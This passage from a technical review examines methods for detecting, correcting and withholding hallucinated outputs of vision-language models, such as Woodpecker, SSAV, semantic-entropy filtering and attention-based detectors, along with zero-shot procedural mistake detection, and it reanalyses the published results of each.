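*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early pipeline of this type. (This is a different team from Yin, Si and Wang, who tested contrastive decoding.) Woodpecker relies mainly on three pretrained models besides the VLM: GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI; BLIP-2, which gives short answers to questions about images; and Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary object detector. Such a detector takes any phrase, draws boxes around the parts of the image that match it, and scores each box.

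Suppose a photograph shows a table with a blue lamp beside it and no chair, and a VLM has written "Beside the table stand a red lamp and a chair." Woodpecker corrects the caption in five stages:

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the main objects: table, lamp and chair.
2. A template asks whether each object is present and how many there are. GPT-3.5 adds questions about attributes, such as "What color is the lamp?"
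3. Grounding DINO finds one table, one lamp and no chair. BLIP-2 answers that the lamp is blue.
4. Woodpecker turns these results into claims: there is one table, there is one lamp, there is no chair, and the lamp is blue.
5. GPT-3.5 rewrites the caption to fit the claims with as few changes as possible: "Beside the table stands a blue lamp." It also adds the coordinates of each object's box, so a reader can check the evidence.

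If Grounding DINO had mistaken a plant stand for a chair, the list would have included a chair and the hallucination would have stayed. The pipeline is also slow. In *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, Wu and colleagues note that for each answer, methods which detect and then correct errors need three to five model calls in sequence, or external models and detectors.

### How much the tools contribute

Yin, Fu and colleagues tested Woodpecker on four models from 2023, using 50 images and 300 questions for each POPE split. These are the results on the adversarial split, with the last column calculated from the published recall and yes-ratio:

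| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73.3% → 80.7% | 85% → 77% | 38% → 16% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 55.0% → 82.3% | 41% → 80% | 31% → 15% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 56.3% → 81.0% | 97% → 79% | 84% → 17% |
| Otter | 66.7% → 83.0% | 91% → 79% | 58% → 13% |

The four models' scores started far apart and ended almost equal, which suggests that the final scores mainly measure Grounding DINO's performance. The paper's headline gain, 30.7 points for MiniGPT-4 on the random split, started from an accuracy of 54.7%, little better than guessing.

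Yin and colleagues also replaced the VLM with a "default" model that answers "yes" to every question regardless of the image, and ran Woodpecker on its answers to MME's hallucination questions. MME asks two questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", so the default model alone is right 50% of the time. Woodpecker raised this to 79.2%. The detector alone produced most of the gain on existence and counting, and BLIP-2 alone produced most of the gain on colour.

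A better VLM therefore has less to gain from the same tools. Yin, Si and Wang measured 83.6% for LLaVA-1.5 on the full adversarial split with greedy decoding alone, slightly above all four corrected models. The comparison is rough, because 300 questions give a margin of error of about four points. But a detector of this quality would probably not improve LLaVA-1.5 if its results replaced the model's answers wherever the two disagreed.

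The evidence on descriptions is thin. GPT-4V rated answers to ten description requests, and LLaVA's score out of 10 rose from 7.1 to 7.8 for accuracy and from 7.1 to 8.6 for detail. Yin and colleagues attribute the gain in detail to the added box coordinates.

### Asking the detector four times

A detector's score depends on the wording of the phrase it is given, and background texture can produce a high score by chance. In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to filter out these chance scores. Their method, SSAV, gives the detector OWL-ViT four phrases for each object: "chair", "a photo of chair", "an image containing chair" and "chair in the scene". If the image contains a chair, all four phrases should produce high scores in the same place.

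SSAV takes the best box for each phrase and treats two boxes as agreeing if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. It then computes

S = √(s × ρ × u × d)

Here *s* is the average score of the four best boxes, *ρ* is the share of phrases in the largest group of agreeing boxes, and *u* is the average overlap within that group. The last factor, *d*, measures how clearly each best box beats the runner-up, from 0.5 for a tie to 1. With invented figures for the photograph of the table and lamp, the calculation looks like this:

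| | s | ρ | u | d | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.40 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Chair | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

For captions, SSAV deletes mentions of objects whose *S* falls below a threshold, using fixed editing rules instead of a language model. For yes/no questions, it adds λ(S − τ) to the VLM's "yes" margin, so the detector adjusts the answer without replacing it. λ controls the detector's influence, and τ is the value of *S* above which the adjustment favors "yes" and below which it favors "no".

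LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions, averaged over COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, rose from 79.9% to 83.1%, but its accuracy on the random questions fell from 90.3% to 88.5%. As with Woodpecker, weaker models gained more. mPLUG-Owl2's accuracy on the adversarial questions rose from 67.8% to 80.8%.

Part of the gain may come from a shifted threshold for "yes". Judging from the published scores on GQA's adversarial questions, SSAV lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate of "yes" answers from 37% to 17% for absent objects, but also from 92% to 81% for present ones. If the original margins formed two bell curves of equal width, shifting the threshold by a constant to reach the same hallucination rate would have raised accuracy from 77.7% to about 81%, compared with 82.0% for SSAV. Ren and colleagues did not test a constant shift in their ablations, but they did shuffle the spatial part of the score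 (ρ × u × d) among questions. This lowered its AUC for telling present from absent objects from 0.63 to 0.50 (chance), so the spatial score does contain information about the image, though not much on adversarial questions.

The caption results are stronger. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.4% to 32.8%. When Ren and colleagues instead deleted the same number of objects at random, the share fell to 43.4%. Over a third of the improvement therefore came from deleting objects at all, and the rest came from choosing which ones to delete. Averaging the four scores without comparing boxes gave 33.0%, so the spatial calculation hardly mattered here.

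SSAV also deleted correct statements. It rejected 464 of 1,569 object claims, but only 373 of the 1,569 were clearly hallucinated and another 38 had ambiguous labels. At least 53 of the rejected claims were therefore correct, and probably many more, since SSAV missed some hallucinations: a third of the edited captions still mentioned an absent object. Recall after editing was 75.7%. Guo and colleagues measured 81% recall for LLaVA-1.5's unedited captions, which had almost the same hallucination rate as SSAV's captions before editing.

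However, the check took only 0.37 seconds per image, which added 16% to the 2.36 seconds needed to write the caption.

### Admitting or rejecting whole sentences

A method from October 2026 drops the outside tools and has the VLM score its own finished sentences. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, call it EGVCA. For each sentence it computes

E = average log-probability per token with the image − the same average with a blank image

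EGVCA always keeps the first sentence. It keeps each later sentence only if *E* reaches a threshold. For LLaVA-1.5 the threshold is 0.25, which means the image must make the sentence's tokens about 28% more probable on average (e^0.25 = 1.28). When a sentence fails, EGVCA discards it and everything after it.

With captions of up to 64 tokens, EGVCA reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object from 21.9% to 10.9%, but it also shortened the captions from 3.3 sentences to 1.5. In the original captions, 4.1% of the objects named in the first sentence were absent, compared with 6.8% in the second and 17.9% from the fourth onwards. With EGVCA, 5.8% of the objects named across the whole caption were absent, so keeping only the first sentence of each original caption would have given a lower rate without any scoring.

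A fairer comparison would cut captions at random to the same average length. Among sentences that name objects, 6.7% of first sentences and 10.5% of second sentences mention one that is not in the image. If a program kept one sentence in 54% of captions and two in the rest, and errors were independent, about 11% of captions would mention an absent object. That matches EGVCA's result, so the evidence score may add nothing beyond shortening. Han and colleagues report that the shortened captions overlapped more with human-written ones, but COCO's human captions are single sentences, so shorter captions naturally resemble them more.

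For yes/no questions, EGVCA adjusts the "yes" margin instead. With the settings for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, the formula simplifies to

new margin = 2m − m₀ + V − 2

where *m* and *m₀* are the margins with the real and the blank image, and *V* is the value of *E* for the object's name. The first two terms are VCD's formula with α = 1. Han and colleagues present claim admission as an alternative to contrastive decoding, but for these questions it contains a contrastive step. The effects on COCO's adversarial split, calculated from accuracy and F1, were:

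| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.5% → 81.0% | 77% → 86% | 10% → 24% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 69.5% → 69.4% | 67% → 84% | 28% → 46% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 80.9% → 82.4% | 88% → 88% | 26% → 23% |

Two of the three models wrongly identified far more absent objects as present. Han and colleagues emphasise F1, which rewards "yes" answers and so hides most of this harm. Only mPLUG-Owl2 improved by hallucinating less. For captions, the method takes 1.49 times as long as greedy decoding and discards about half of the text it generates.

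### Judges trained on marked errors

People can mark any kind of mistake, not just the object errors that detectors check for, and a model can learn from their marks. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024) introduces M-HalDetect, a dataset built for this purpose. InstructBLIP generated 16,000 descriptions, four for each of 4,000 COCO images, and ten annotators marked passages in them as accurate, inaccurate or analysis (subjective interpretation).

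Gunjal and colleagues trained a copy of InstructBLIP on these marks as a reward model, a model that scores output, to estimate whether each sentence contains a hallucination. This reward model was 79% accurate when it only had to separate inaccurate sentences from all others. They then had the original InstructBLIP write 64 descriptions of an image and kept the one with the best average score. The method requires training the reward model, though not the model that writes the descriptions.

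People then checked descriptions of 50 new images and counted the share of inaccurate words, excluding analysis from the count. The share fell from 29% with ordinary decoding to 18% with the best of 16 and 13% with the best of 64. The descriptions the judge rated lowest had 47%. The judge's ratings therefore separate good descriptions from bad ones, but the method can only select from what the generator writes.

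Using the same judge to choose among 16 descriptions also reduced hallucination in other models. LLaVA's rate fell by 15%, from 19.5% to 16.6%. Gunjal and colleagues claim a 57% reduction for mPLUG-Owl, but the fall in their table, from 52.4% to 29.3%, is 44%.

The paper calls the method too slow for practical use, because generation time grows with the number of descriptions. Training InstructBLIP on the same marks cut the hallucination rate to 17%, about as much as choosing from 16 descriptions, without generating the extra descriptions. The paper also reports slightly more generic text. A control that picked the shortest or vaguest of the 64 descriptions would show how much of the gain comes from caution.

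*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026), presented at the CVPR computer vision conference, marks the exact words that are wrong in a caption and suggests replacements. It uses two trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The first lists the wrong words and classifies each as an object, attribute, number, text, relation or fact error. A simple program inserts the marks into the caption, so the models cannot accidentally change the rest. The second copy reviews each mark in context and proposes a correction.

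ZINA is a model that finds errors in descriptions written by other models and classifies them by type. To train and test it, Wada and colleagues had 211 people mark errors in 6,854 descriptions by twelve models, and made another 20,000 examples by inserting errors into correct descriptions. ZINA scored an F1 of 45.2 for finding errors and their types, compared with 29.4 for GPT-4o. Wada and colleagues acknowledge that it often misses hallucinations.

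ZINA also receives a detailed description of the image written by a person, which a user asking about a new photograph wouldn't have. With the same description, GPT-4o scored 27.0 without seeing the image, only 2.4 points less than when it saw the image, so the test may mostly measure how well a model compares two texts. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) guards against a related shortcut, in which a checker spots errors because they sound implausible. Gemini 3 Flash inserts errors into verified captions, GPT-5.2 looks for them without the image, and the benchmark keeps only the errors GPT-5.2 misses.

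### Where checking fails

Detectors can miss objects that are present and report objects that are absent. *DASH* (2025) describes a hand check of OWLv2, a successor to OWL-ViT, which failed to find clearly visible pots and faucets and did not count trucks or vans as cars. Most of its errors involved a few kinds of object, so a checker with a good average score can still routinely delete true statements about certain kinds. Grounding DINO can also draw high-scoring boxes around background objects of the wrong kind (*From COCO to COCO-FP*, 2024), and a stricter threshold would not remove those. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the design of detectors that locate a described object, which presupposes that the object exists and so makes absent objects hard to reject.

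SSAV in particular has trouble with images that contain several objects of the same kind. If a photograph shows three chairs, the four phrases may point to different chairs, and this disagreement lowers the claim's score even if the claim is true. Ren and colleagues list this as a limit of the method, along with small and partly hidden objects.

Other errors never reach the detector. SSAV finds objects in a caption by matching words to a fixed list of categories, so an invented object that isn't on the list stays in the caption. Even with a longer list, a check for objects would miss most errors. In the GPT-4o captions that Wada and colleagues analysed, 30% of errors concerned objects, 35% attributes, 12% text in the image, 10% numbers and 8% relations.

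Relations are especially hard to check. On MME's position questions, Woodpecker raised LLaVA's score from 53 to 55 and Otter's from 50 to 52. Random guessing would average 75. Yin and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 is poor at judging position and that GPT-3.5 may not be able to infer it from box coordinates. *RelCheck* adds a graph of how objects relate and a geometric comparison of their boxes. It says Woodpecker has no structure for relations, although Woodpecker includes some as plain sentences, such as one about a cat lying next to a dog.

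A checker can also misread the caption. "There is no chair beside the table" mentions a chair without claiming that one is there, but a program that matches words would look for the chair, fail to find it and mark a true sentence for editing. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) finds that such cases are rare in LLaVA-1.5's captions, but that newer models produce about one for every ten hallucinations. Woodpecker prompts GPT-3.5 to extract only objects that the text presents as certain, which should avoid some of these mistakes.

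Results also depend on what a method does when the detector fails to find an object. Woodpecker treats the object as absent and writes, for example, "There is no chair", so one missed detection can remove a correct statement. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) uses a reimplementation that skips such objects. This protects real objects that the detector misses, but the rewriting model is no longer told explicitly that the chair is absent, so comparisons with this version may understate Woodpecker's ability to remove invented objects. A method could instead keep the claim and flag it, or withhold the answer when the detector and the VLM disagree.

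## Detecting unreliable answers and withholding them

A system can withhold a doubtful answer instead of correcting it. One reason to do so is disagreement with an external detector, but there are also warning signs in the VLM itself. Its answers may vary when someone repeats the question, and its hidden states or attention may look different when it is about to make a mistake. Selective answering means answering only the questions that pass such a check, and coverage is the share of questions answered.

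### Asking the same question several times

Discrete semantic entropy (DSE) measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for text-only models. The system asks the same question several times, using sampling so that the answers can vary, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "A lamp" and "It is a lamp" therefore count as one answer. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then

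DSE = −Σ p log₁₀ p

summed over the groups. Sanogo and Ardiccioni used a related measure of disagreement to decide when to look at the image again, whereas here a high value means that the system gives no answer.

Suppose a model answers "What is beside the table?" ten times, saying "lamp" seven times, "vase" twice and "chair" once. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which contribute 0.108, 0.140 and 0.100, so the DSE is 0.35. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 1 if all ten differed. The system would withhold its answer with a cutoff of 0.3 but give one with a cutoff of 0.6.

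### A test in radiology

DSE needs only a model's text output, so it works on closed commercial models. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They used 500 questions from VQA-Med 2019, a medical benchmark, and 206 hospital images with a confirmed diagnosis. Each model answered every question 15 times, then grouped its own answers. The researchers marked only a separate answer, sampled with very little randomness, as right or wrong.

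| Model | No filter | DSE up to 0.6 | DSE up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.7% of 706 correct | 65.9% of 499 correct | 76.3% of 334 correct |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.8% of 706 correct | 60.4% of 626 correct | 68.3% of 499 correct |

The paper gives 62.9% and 63.8%, but these must be misprints for 65.9% and 68.3%, because they contradict its results for the two datasets and the gains it reports. At the stricter cutoff, GPT-4o still answered 47% of the questions and GPT-4.1 answered 71%.

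The filter did not make either model better at reading scans. Without it, GPT-4o gave 365 right answers and 341 wrong ones. With the stricter cutoff, it gave 255 right and 79 wrong and withheld the other 372, 110 of which would have been right. A user would see far fewer errors, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 52% to 36%. The 76.3% accuracy applies only to the questions GPT-4o still answered, which were easier.

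They were easier largely because the filter removed one type of question. VQA-Med has 125 questions each about the kind of scan, the plane of the image, the organ shown and the abnormality. GPT-4o got only 14% of the abnormality questions right, and the filter kept 11 of them, compared with 114 of the questions about the kind of scan. A cruder rule would be to refuse every abnormality question without sampling any answers. The published figures show how it would have done on VQA-Med:

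| Model | No filter | DSE up to 0.3 | Refuse all abnormality questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% of 500 | 79.0% of 305 | 74.1% of 375 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.2% of 500 | 76.1% of 373 | 80.0% of 375 |

For GPT-4.1, the crude rule is more accurate at almost the same coverage. The rule was chosen with hindsight, and a radiologist would have little use for a system that never discusses abnormalities, but the DSE filter also refused most questions about abnormalities. The hospital images are a better test because all the questions about them ask for a diagnosis. The filter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on these images from 34.5% to 45.2% while keeping 126 of the 206 cases, so DSE does provide some information about which answers are wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 48.3%, but the filter kept only 29 cases, too few to rule out chance.

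Answers to questions with few possible answers pass the cutoffs more easily, because their DSE cannot rise as high. If 15 answers split nine to six between two options, the DSE is 0.29, which passes even the stricter cutoff. If they split as evenly as possible among four options, it is 0.599, which passes the looser one. This may be why the looser cutoff removed none of the questions about the kind of scan. On yes/no questions such as POPE's, a cutoff of 0.3 would withhold an answer only when the 15 answers split eight to seven. Wienholt and colleagues recommend choosing the cutoff separately for each model and clinical use, and the type of question seems to matter too.

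A mistake that the model repeats in every sample passes any cutoff. If all ten answers in the earlier example had been "chair", the DSE would have been 0. GPT-4o misidentified one scan as "Noncontrast MRI" with a DSE of 0. The stricter cutoff let through 158 of GPT-4.1's 319 wrong answers. It kept 31 answers about abnormalities, and 28 of them were wrong. Errors caused by language priors are likely to repeat in this way, because sampling again does not change the priors.

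The method took about 6 seconds and cost $0.72 per question with GPT-4o. Most of the cost came from the 210 comparisons needed to group 15 answers. Wienholt and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and note that a person had already chosen the most informative slice of each hospital scan.

### Predicting an error before the first word

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict hallucination before the model writes anything. It records three internal representations while the model processes an image and a question: the average output of the vision encoder, the hidden state at the last visual token, and the hidden state at the last token of the question. It then trains a small neural network, called a probe, on each one to predict whether the answer will contain a hallucination. The VLM stays frozen, but the probes need labelled answers and gradient training, which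 puts HALP at the third of Huang's four levels of preparation.

The probe was trained on 80% of 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, including AMBER and POPE, and tested on the rest, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Using the last question token in the final layer, it reached an AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) between 0.90 and 0.93 on seven of eight VLMs, but only 0.61 on the eighth, FastVLM. The two visual signals averaged about 0.69.

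Some of this success may come from the probe recognising the kind of question. For Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and Phi-4, the probe already had an AUC of 0.86 at the earliest layer, where the model has hardly begun to combine the question with the image. Hallucination rates also ranged from 6% in the safest subject area to 47% for questions about video and the order of events. Judging from the published rates, ranking questions only by the average rate for their area would give an AUC of about 0.64. The probe scored 0.86 within the two largest areas, so it must use more than the subject. On questions about video and the order of events, it scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

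The probe may also be detecting the model's upcoming answer. Two thirds of the questions are yes/no questions, and the correct answer to all of AMBER's questions about whether an object exists is "no", so any sign that the model will answer "yes" to one of them reveals an error. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the question and the model's first word would show how much the hidden states add.

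Kogilathota and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a system refused the riskiest questions. With Molmo-7B, the probe caught 80% of the hallucinations, and 54% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. Molmo hallucinated on about 12% of the questions, so out of 1,000 it would refuse about 180, including about 80 it would have answered correctly. About 3% of the remaining answers would be wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL, the probe caught 57% of the hallucinations, and fewer than half of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the test questions to choose each cutoff for flagging answers. Running the probe adds less than 1% to the time needed to generate a 100-token answer.

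### Attention to the model's own words

For captions, a detector can score each object as the model names it. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, proposed the prelim attention score, developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory. "Prelim" is their term for the part of the answer that the model has already written. They argue that a model which leans on its own words rather than the image is likely to be guessing. For an object word at position *k*, the score is

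PAS = (1/H) Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(k, j)

where *Aₕ(k, j)* is the attention that the object word pays to token *j* in attention head *h*, *j* runs over the earlier words of the answer, and *H* is the number of heads in the layer. If "lamp" gives 10% of its attention to the earlier words and "chair" gives 30%, "chair" is the more suspicious. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues use the first layer, which gave the best results. The score needs no training and no extra run.

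On two collections of photographs and three VLMs from 2023, PAS averaged an AUC of 0.85. SVAR, an earlier method that sums attention to the image instead, averaged 0.80, and the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities averaged 0.67. *Seeing Or Guessing?*, a laboratory announcement posted by Clark (2026), suggests that PAS could eventually support checks in medical imaging. But the experiments cover only objects in free descriptions. PAS cannot flag a one-word "yes", because its score is always zero when there are no earlier words to attend to.

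PAS also tends to rise as a caption gets longer, whatever the image shows, because the number of earlier words grows while the number of visual tokens stays fixed. Since hallucinated objects tend to come late, a score that only tracked position would detect many of them. One of Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' own comparisons also suggests that PAS may partly track position. The instruction was the same for every image, yet low attention to it in the first layer predicted hallucination about as accurately as high attention to the earlier words did (0.847 and 0.848).

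### When a word's position does as well

Chen, Yang and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tested this directly in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, comparing seven detectors with a rule that uses only how late an object word comes in the caption. This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied contrastive decoding. The table shows AUCs on 5,000 COCO images for five of the six models tested. GLSim, one of the detectors, compares the model's internal representation of the object word with those of the image and the prompt.

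| Model | PAS | SVAR | GLSim | Position alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.840 | 0.811 | 0.835 | 0.834 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.792 | 0.770 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.647 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.749 | 0.762 | 0.802 | 0.722 |

Position alone came within three or four points of PAS on every model, and dividing it by the caption's length put it ahead of PAS on LLaVA-1.5. The detectors also did worse on the newer models, and the best one changed from model to model. GLSim was best on Gemma-4 but the weakest of the four scores compared on Qwen3-VL. A detector chosen for its results on LLaVA-1.5 could therefore do poorly on another model.

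A similar AUC does not prove that PAS works by tracking position, so Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the captions. For objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, they either deleted all the earlier sentences or replaced them with text unrelated to the image. Both changes remove information, but only deletion moves the object closer to the start of the caption. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attributed to position 98% of the fall in PAS after deletion, 93% of the fall in SVAR and 67% of the fall in GLSim.

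They then kept the captions but replaced the images with plain grey. A detector that relies on the image should fall to chance, as one based on the model's token probabilities did. But on this model, PAS and SVAR distinguished real from hallucinated objects almost as well without the picture as with it.

Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, which moved hallucinations towards the start of the caption. PAS and SVAR then detected hallucinations at close to chance, even though the comparison used objects that appeared in both versions of the caption. On a second image collection and with other prompts that kept the usual order, both detectors still depended on position, but this did less harm. An ordinary change of dataset might therefore not expose the weakness.

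Combining detectors worked better than using one. Precision averaged over all cutoffs was 0.51 for position alone, compared with 0.23 by chance on this model. Adding PAS and SVAR raised it only to 0.53, but adding detectors that depend less on position, including two based only on token probabilities, raised it to 0.71. This required a small trained classifier to weight the scores. Chen and colleagues did not test trained probes or repeated sampling, so their results do not show whether HALP or DSE has similar weaknesses.

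### VLMs as judges of captions

A system can also ask a second VLM whether a sentence is true. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people marked about 104,000 sentences as correct or incorrect, most of them from captions by VLMs and the rest paired with computer-generated images. Each VLM under test saw an image and one sentence, and rated from 0 to 100 how well they matched. The AUCs of five such judges on captions from four models, and on average over eight, were:

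| Judge | ShareGPT | Llama-4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.852 | 0.830 | 0.758 | 0.542 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5 | 0.854 | 0.784 | 0.698 | 0.604 | 0.779 |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 0.808 | 0.599 | 0.658 | 0.562 | 0.706 |
| GPT-4o | 0.758 | 0.639 | 0.559 | 0.589 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.686 | 0.610 | 0.613 | 0.565 | 0.624 |

The better the captioning model, the harder its errors were to find. ShareGPT made errors in 27% of its sentences and GPT-5 in 6.5%, but GPT-5's errors were subtler. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.758 on GPT-5's captions, would raise many false alarms. If its ratings for correct and incorrect sentences formed two bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that caught half of the errors would flag about 180 of every 1,000 sentences, including about 150 correct ones.

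Models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. Llama-4 scored 0.599 on its own captions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.830 on the same captions. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.542 on its own captions is less conclusive, because every other judge found them difficult too. Having a model check its own output is therefore risky, and a second model helps only if it can detect errors that the first one missed.

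Judges gave higher ratings to sentences from the start of a caption, whether or not the sentences were correct. The judges saw each sentence alone, so they could not have used its position. Saito and colleagues suggest this is because opening sentences are more generic and resemble text common in training data. The judges were weakest on errors of number and direction, such as which way something faces. When told that a sentence contained an error and asked to point to it, the best model reached an average precision of only 24%.

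A weak judge can still be useful when discarding good sentences does little harm. Llama-4 had an AUC of 0.678 on GPT-4o's captions, but only 5% of the sentences in its top-rated fifth were wrong. That would suit someone collecting training captions, who can discard the other four fifths, but it would be less suitable for someone who needs a full description of one image.

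## Finding people's mistakes with frozen models

Some systems use VLMs to find mistakes in what people do, rather than in text. The model receives a video or photograph and a set of instructions, such as a recipe or safety rules, and reports where the person did not follow them. For example, a cook may leave out an ingredient, or a builder may work beside an unguarded edge. A frozen model is attractive for this task because training requires many labelled videos, and even a small change to the procedure can require new ones.

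Hallucination can make a model raise false alarms or miss real mistakes. If a recipe says to add raisins and the model misidentifies them as coffee, it reports a mistake that the cook did not make. If the recipe says to stir with a spoon and the cook uses a knife, a model that misidentifies the knife as a spoon misses the mistake. False alarms also occur without hallucination, when the model recognizes the scene correctly but misjudges whether the cook followed the instructions, so a system that hallucinates less can still raise many of them.

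### Zero-shot detection at chance level

*CaptainCook4D* (Peddi, Arya and colleagues, 2023) contains 384 recordings, 94.5 hours in total, of eight people cooking 24 recipes in real kitchens with cameras on their heads. The cooks followed the recipe in some recordings and made mistakes in others, many of them planned, such as using the wrong amount, skipping a step or heating something for too long.

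The team tested two open VLMs for video, Video-LLaVA and TimeChat, "zero-shot", meaning without any training on the task. They cut the videos into steps beforehand and asked the models whether each step contained an error. In one version, they asked a single question per step. In another, they asked a separate question for each type of error and counted the step as wrong if any answer indicated a mistake. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that about 35% of the steps contained an error.

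| Model and version | F1 | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, one question | 6.7 | 4% | 4% |
| TimeChat, one question | 2.3 | 1% | 1% |
| Video-LLaVA, several questions | 41.8 | 49% | 45% |
| TimeChat, several questions | 46.1 | 70% | 70% |

Peddi and colleagues write that the specific questions focused the models on the relevant parts of the video and improved performance. But although TimeChat's F1 rose from 2 to 46, it flagged correct steps as often as wrong ones, so it was no better at telling them apart. A program that flagged every step would have scored an F1 of about 51.

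Combining the answers this way increases false alarms. If a model wrongly detects an error 18% of the time on each of six independent questions, it will flag 70% of correct steps.

Classifiers trained on the dataset did only slightly better. Their best AUC was 0.76 when steps from the same recording could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.65 when Peddi and colleagues assigned each recording entirely to one or the other.

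### Asking questions before judging

A model that gives only a verdict leaves the user unable to check what it saw. Storks, Bar-Yossef and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Coherent Procedural Mistake Detection*, had VLMs gather evidence first. The model receives an instruction and a single frame of video, and then works in a loop:

1. It writes a yes/no question about the scene, based on the instruction and the earlier questions and answers.
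2. It answers the question from the frame alone. If the chosen answer has a probability of 60% or less, the system records "unsure".
3. It judges from the frame and all the answers so far whether the person completed the instruction.
4. It stops when the verdict is confident or no longer changes much, or after ten questions.

A VLM's most probable questions were often of little use, so Storks and colleagues used a separate text model to choose better ones. This model estimates the probability *p* that the person succeeded, given the questions and answers. A question's relevance is the difference between *p* after a "yes" and *p* after a "no". For the instruction "Put the lamp on the table", *p* might be 0.90 after a "yes" to "Is the lamp on the table?" and 0.05 after a "no", a relevance of 0.85. "Is the table brown?" would give about the same *p* either way, so its relevance would be near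 zero. A second measure, informativeness, is 1 minus the entropy of *p* in bits. It is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.53 when *p* is 0.9.

The best version chose questions by these two measures and drew on extra candidates modelled on questions written by people. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 60.7% to 67.8%. The table shows three other models, with a control in which the model gave its verdict without asking anything:

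| Model | No questions | Model's own questions | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.2% | 63.5% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.2-Vision | 64.6% | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 55.4% | not tested |

Questions helped InstructBLIP but made the two newer models worse. GPT-4o lost 14 points and ended close to the 50% expected from guessing. Storks and colleagues say the columns are not directly comparable because the control does not include justifications for its verdicts. But a justification is less useful if producing it makes the verdict wrong more often. One likely reason for the loss is that the model uses every answer as evidence for its verdict, so a hallucinated answer can make the verdict wrong. In one example, LLaVA correctly found a bottle of mustard on a countertop, then wrongly detected it on the floor as well.

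When the researchers trained LLaVA to write more relevant questions, relevance rose from 75.5% to 95.0%, but the accuracy of the verdicts fell from 67.8% to 64.2%. They suspect that highly relevant questions are harder to answer because they combine several details. For instance, one question was whether there was soil around a seedling and a trowel in the person's hand.

The test contains few real mistakes. Storks and colleagues made the mistake examples by pairing an instruction with a frame from another moment or another video. In about 70% of them, the frame comes from an action on a different object, so the model mainly has to notice that the text and the image do not match. Mistakes are also hard to judge from a single frame. When three people judged each of 100 examples, their majority verdict was right 72% of the time.

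### ZeProM

Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection*, gave a frozen VLM a whole video and asked it to do everything in one answer. Their method, ZeProM, uses Qwen3.5, an open model, and supplies four frames per second with a numbered list of the recipe's steps. The prompt tells the model to:

1. Divide the video into segments, each with a start time, an end time and a description of the action.
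2. Match each segment to a step on the list, or mark it as background or unexpected.
3. Compare the objects, tools and places with those in the step, and mark the segment as an error if any important detail differs.
4. Explain each error and list the steps that the person never performed.

The model gives a description before its verdict, as in the question-based method, but here it sees the whole video while it judges. Asking for errors directly, without dividing the video, lowered F1 from 41.0 to 32.8. Adding a graph of the dependencies between steps did not help, and Ozsoy and colleagues report that it tended to confuse the model.

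They compared ZeProM with four systems trained on labelled videos. On EgoPER, a collection of 385 videos of five simple recipes, they measured error detection accuracy (EDA) and F1, which counts a segment only if it overlaps sufficiently with the true one. The averages were:

| System | Trained on the task | EDA | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPED | Yes | 57.0 | 22.5 |
| AMNAR | Yes | 64.4 | 29.4 |
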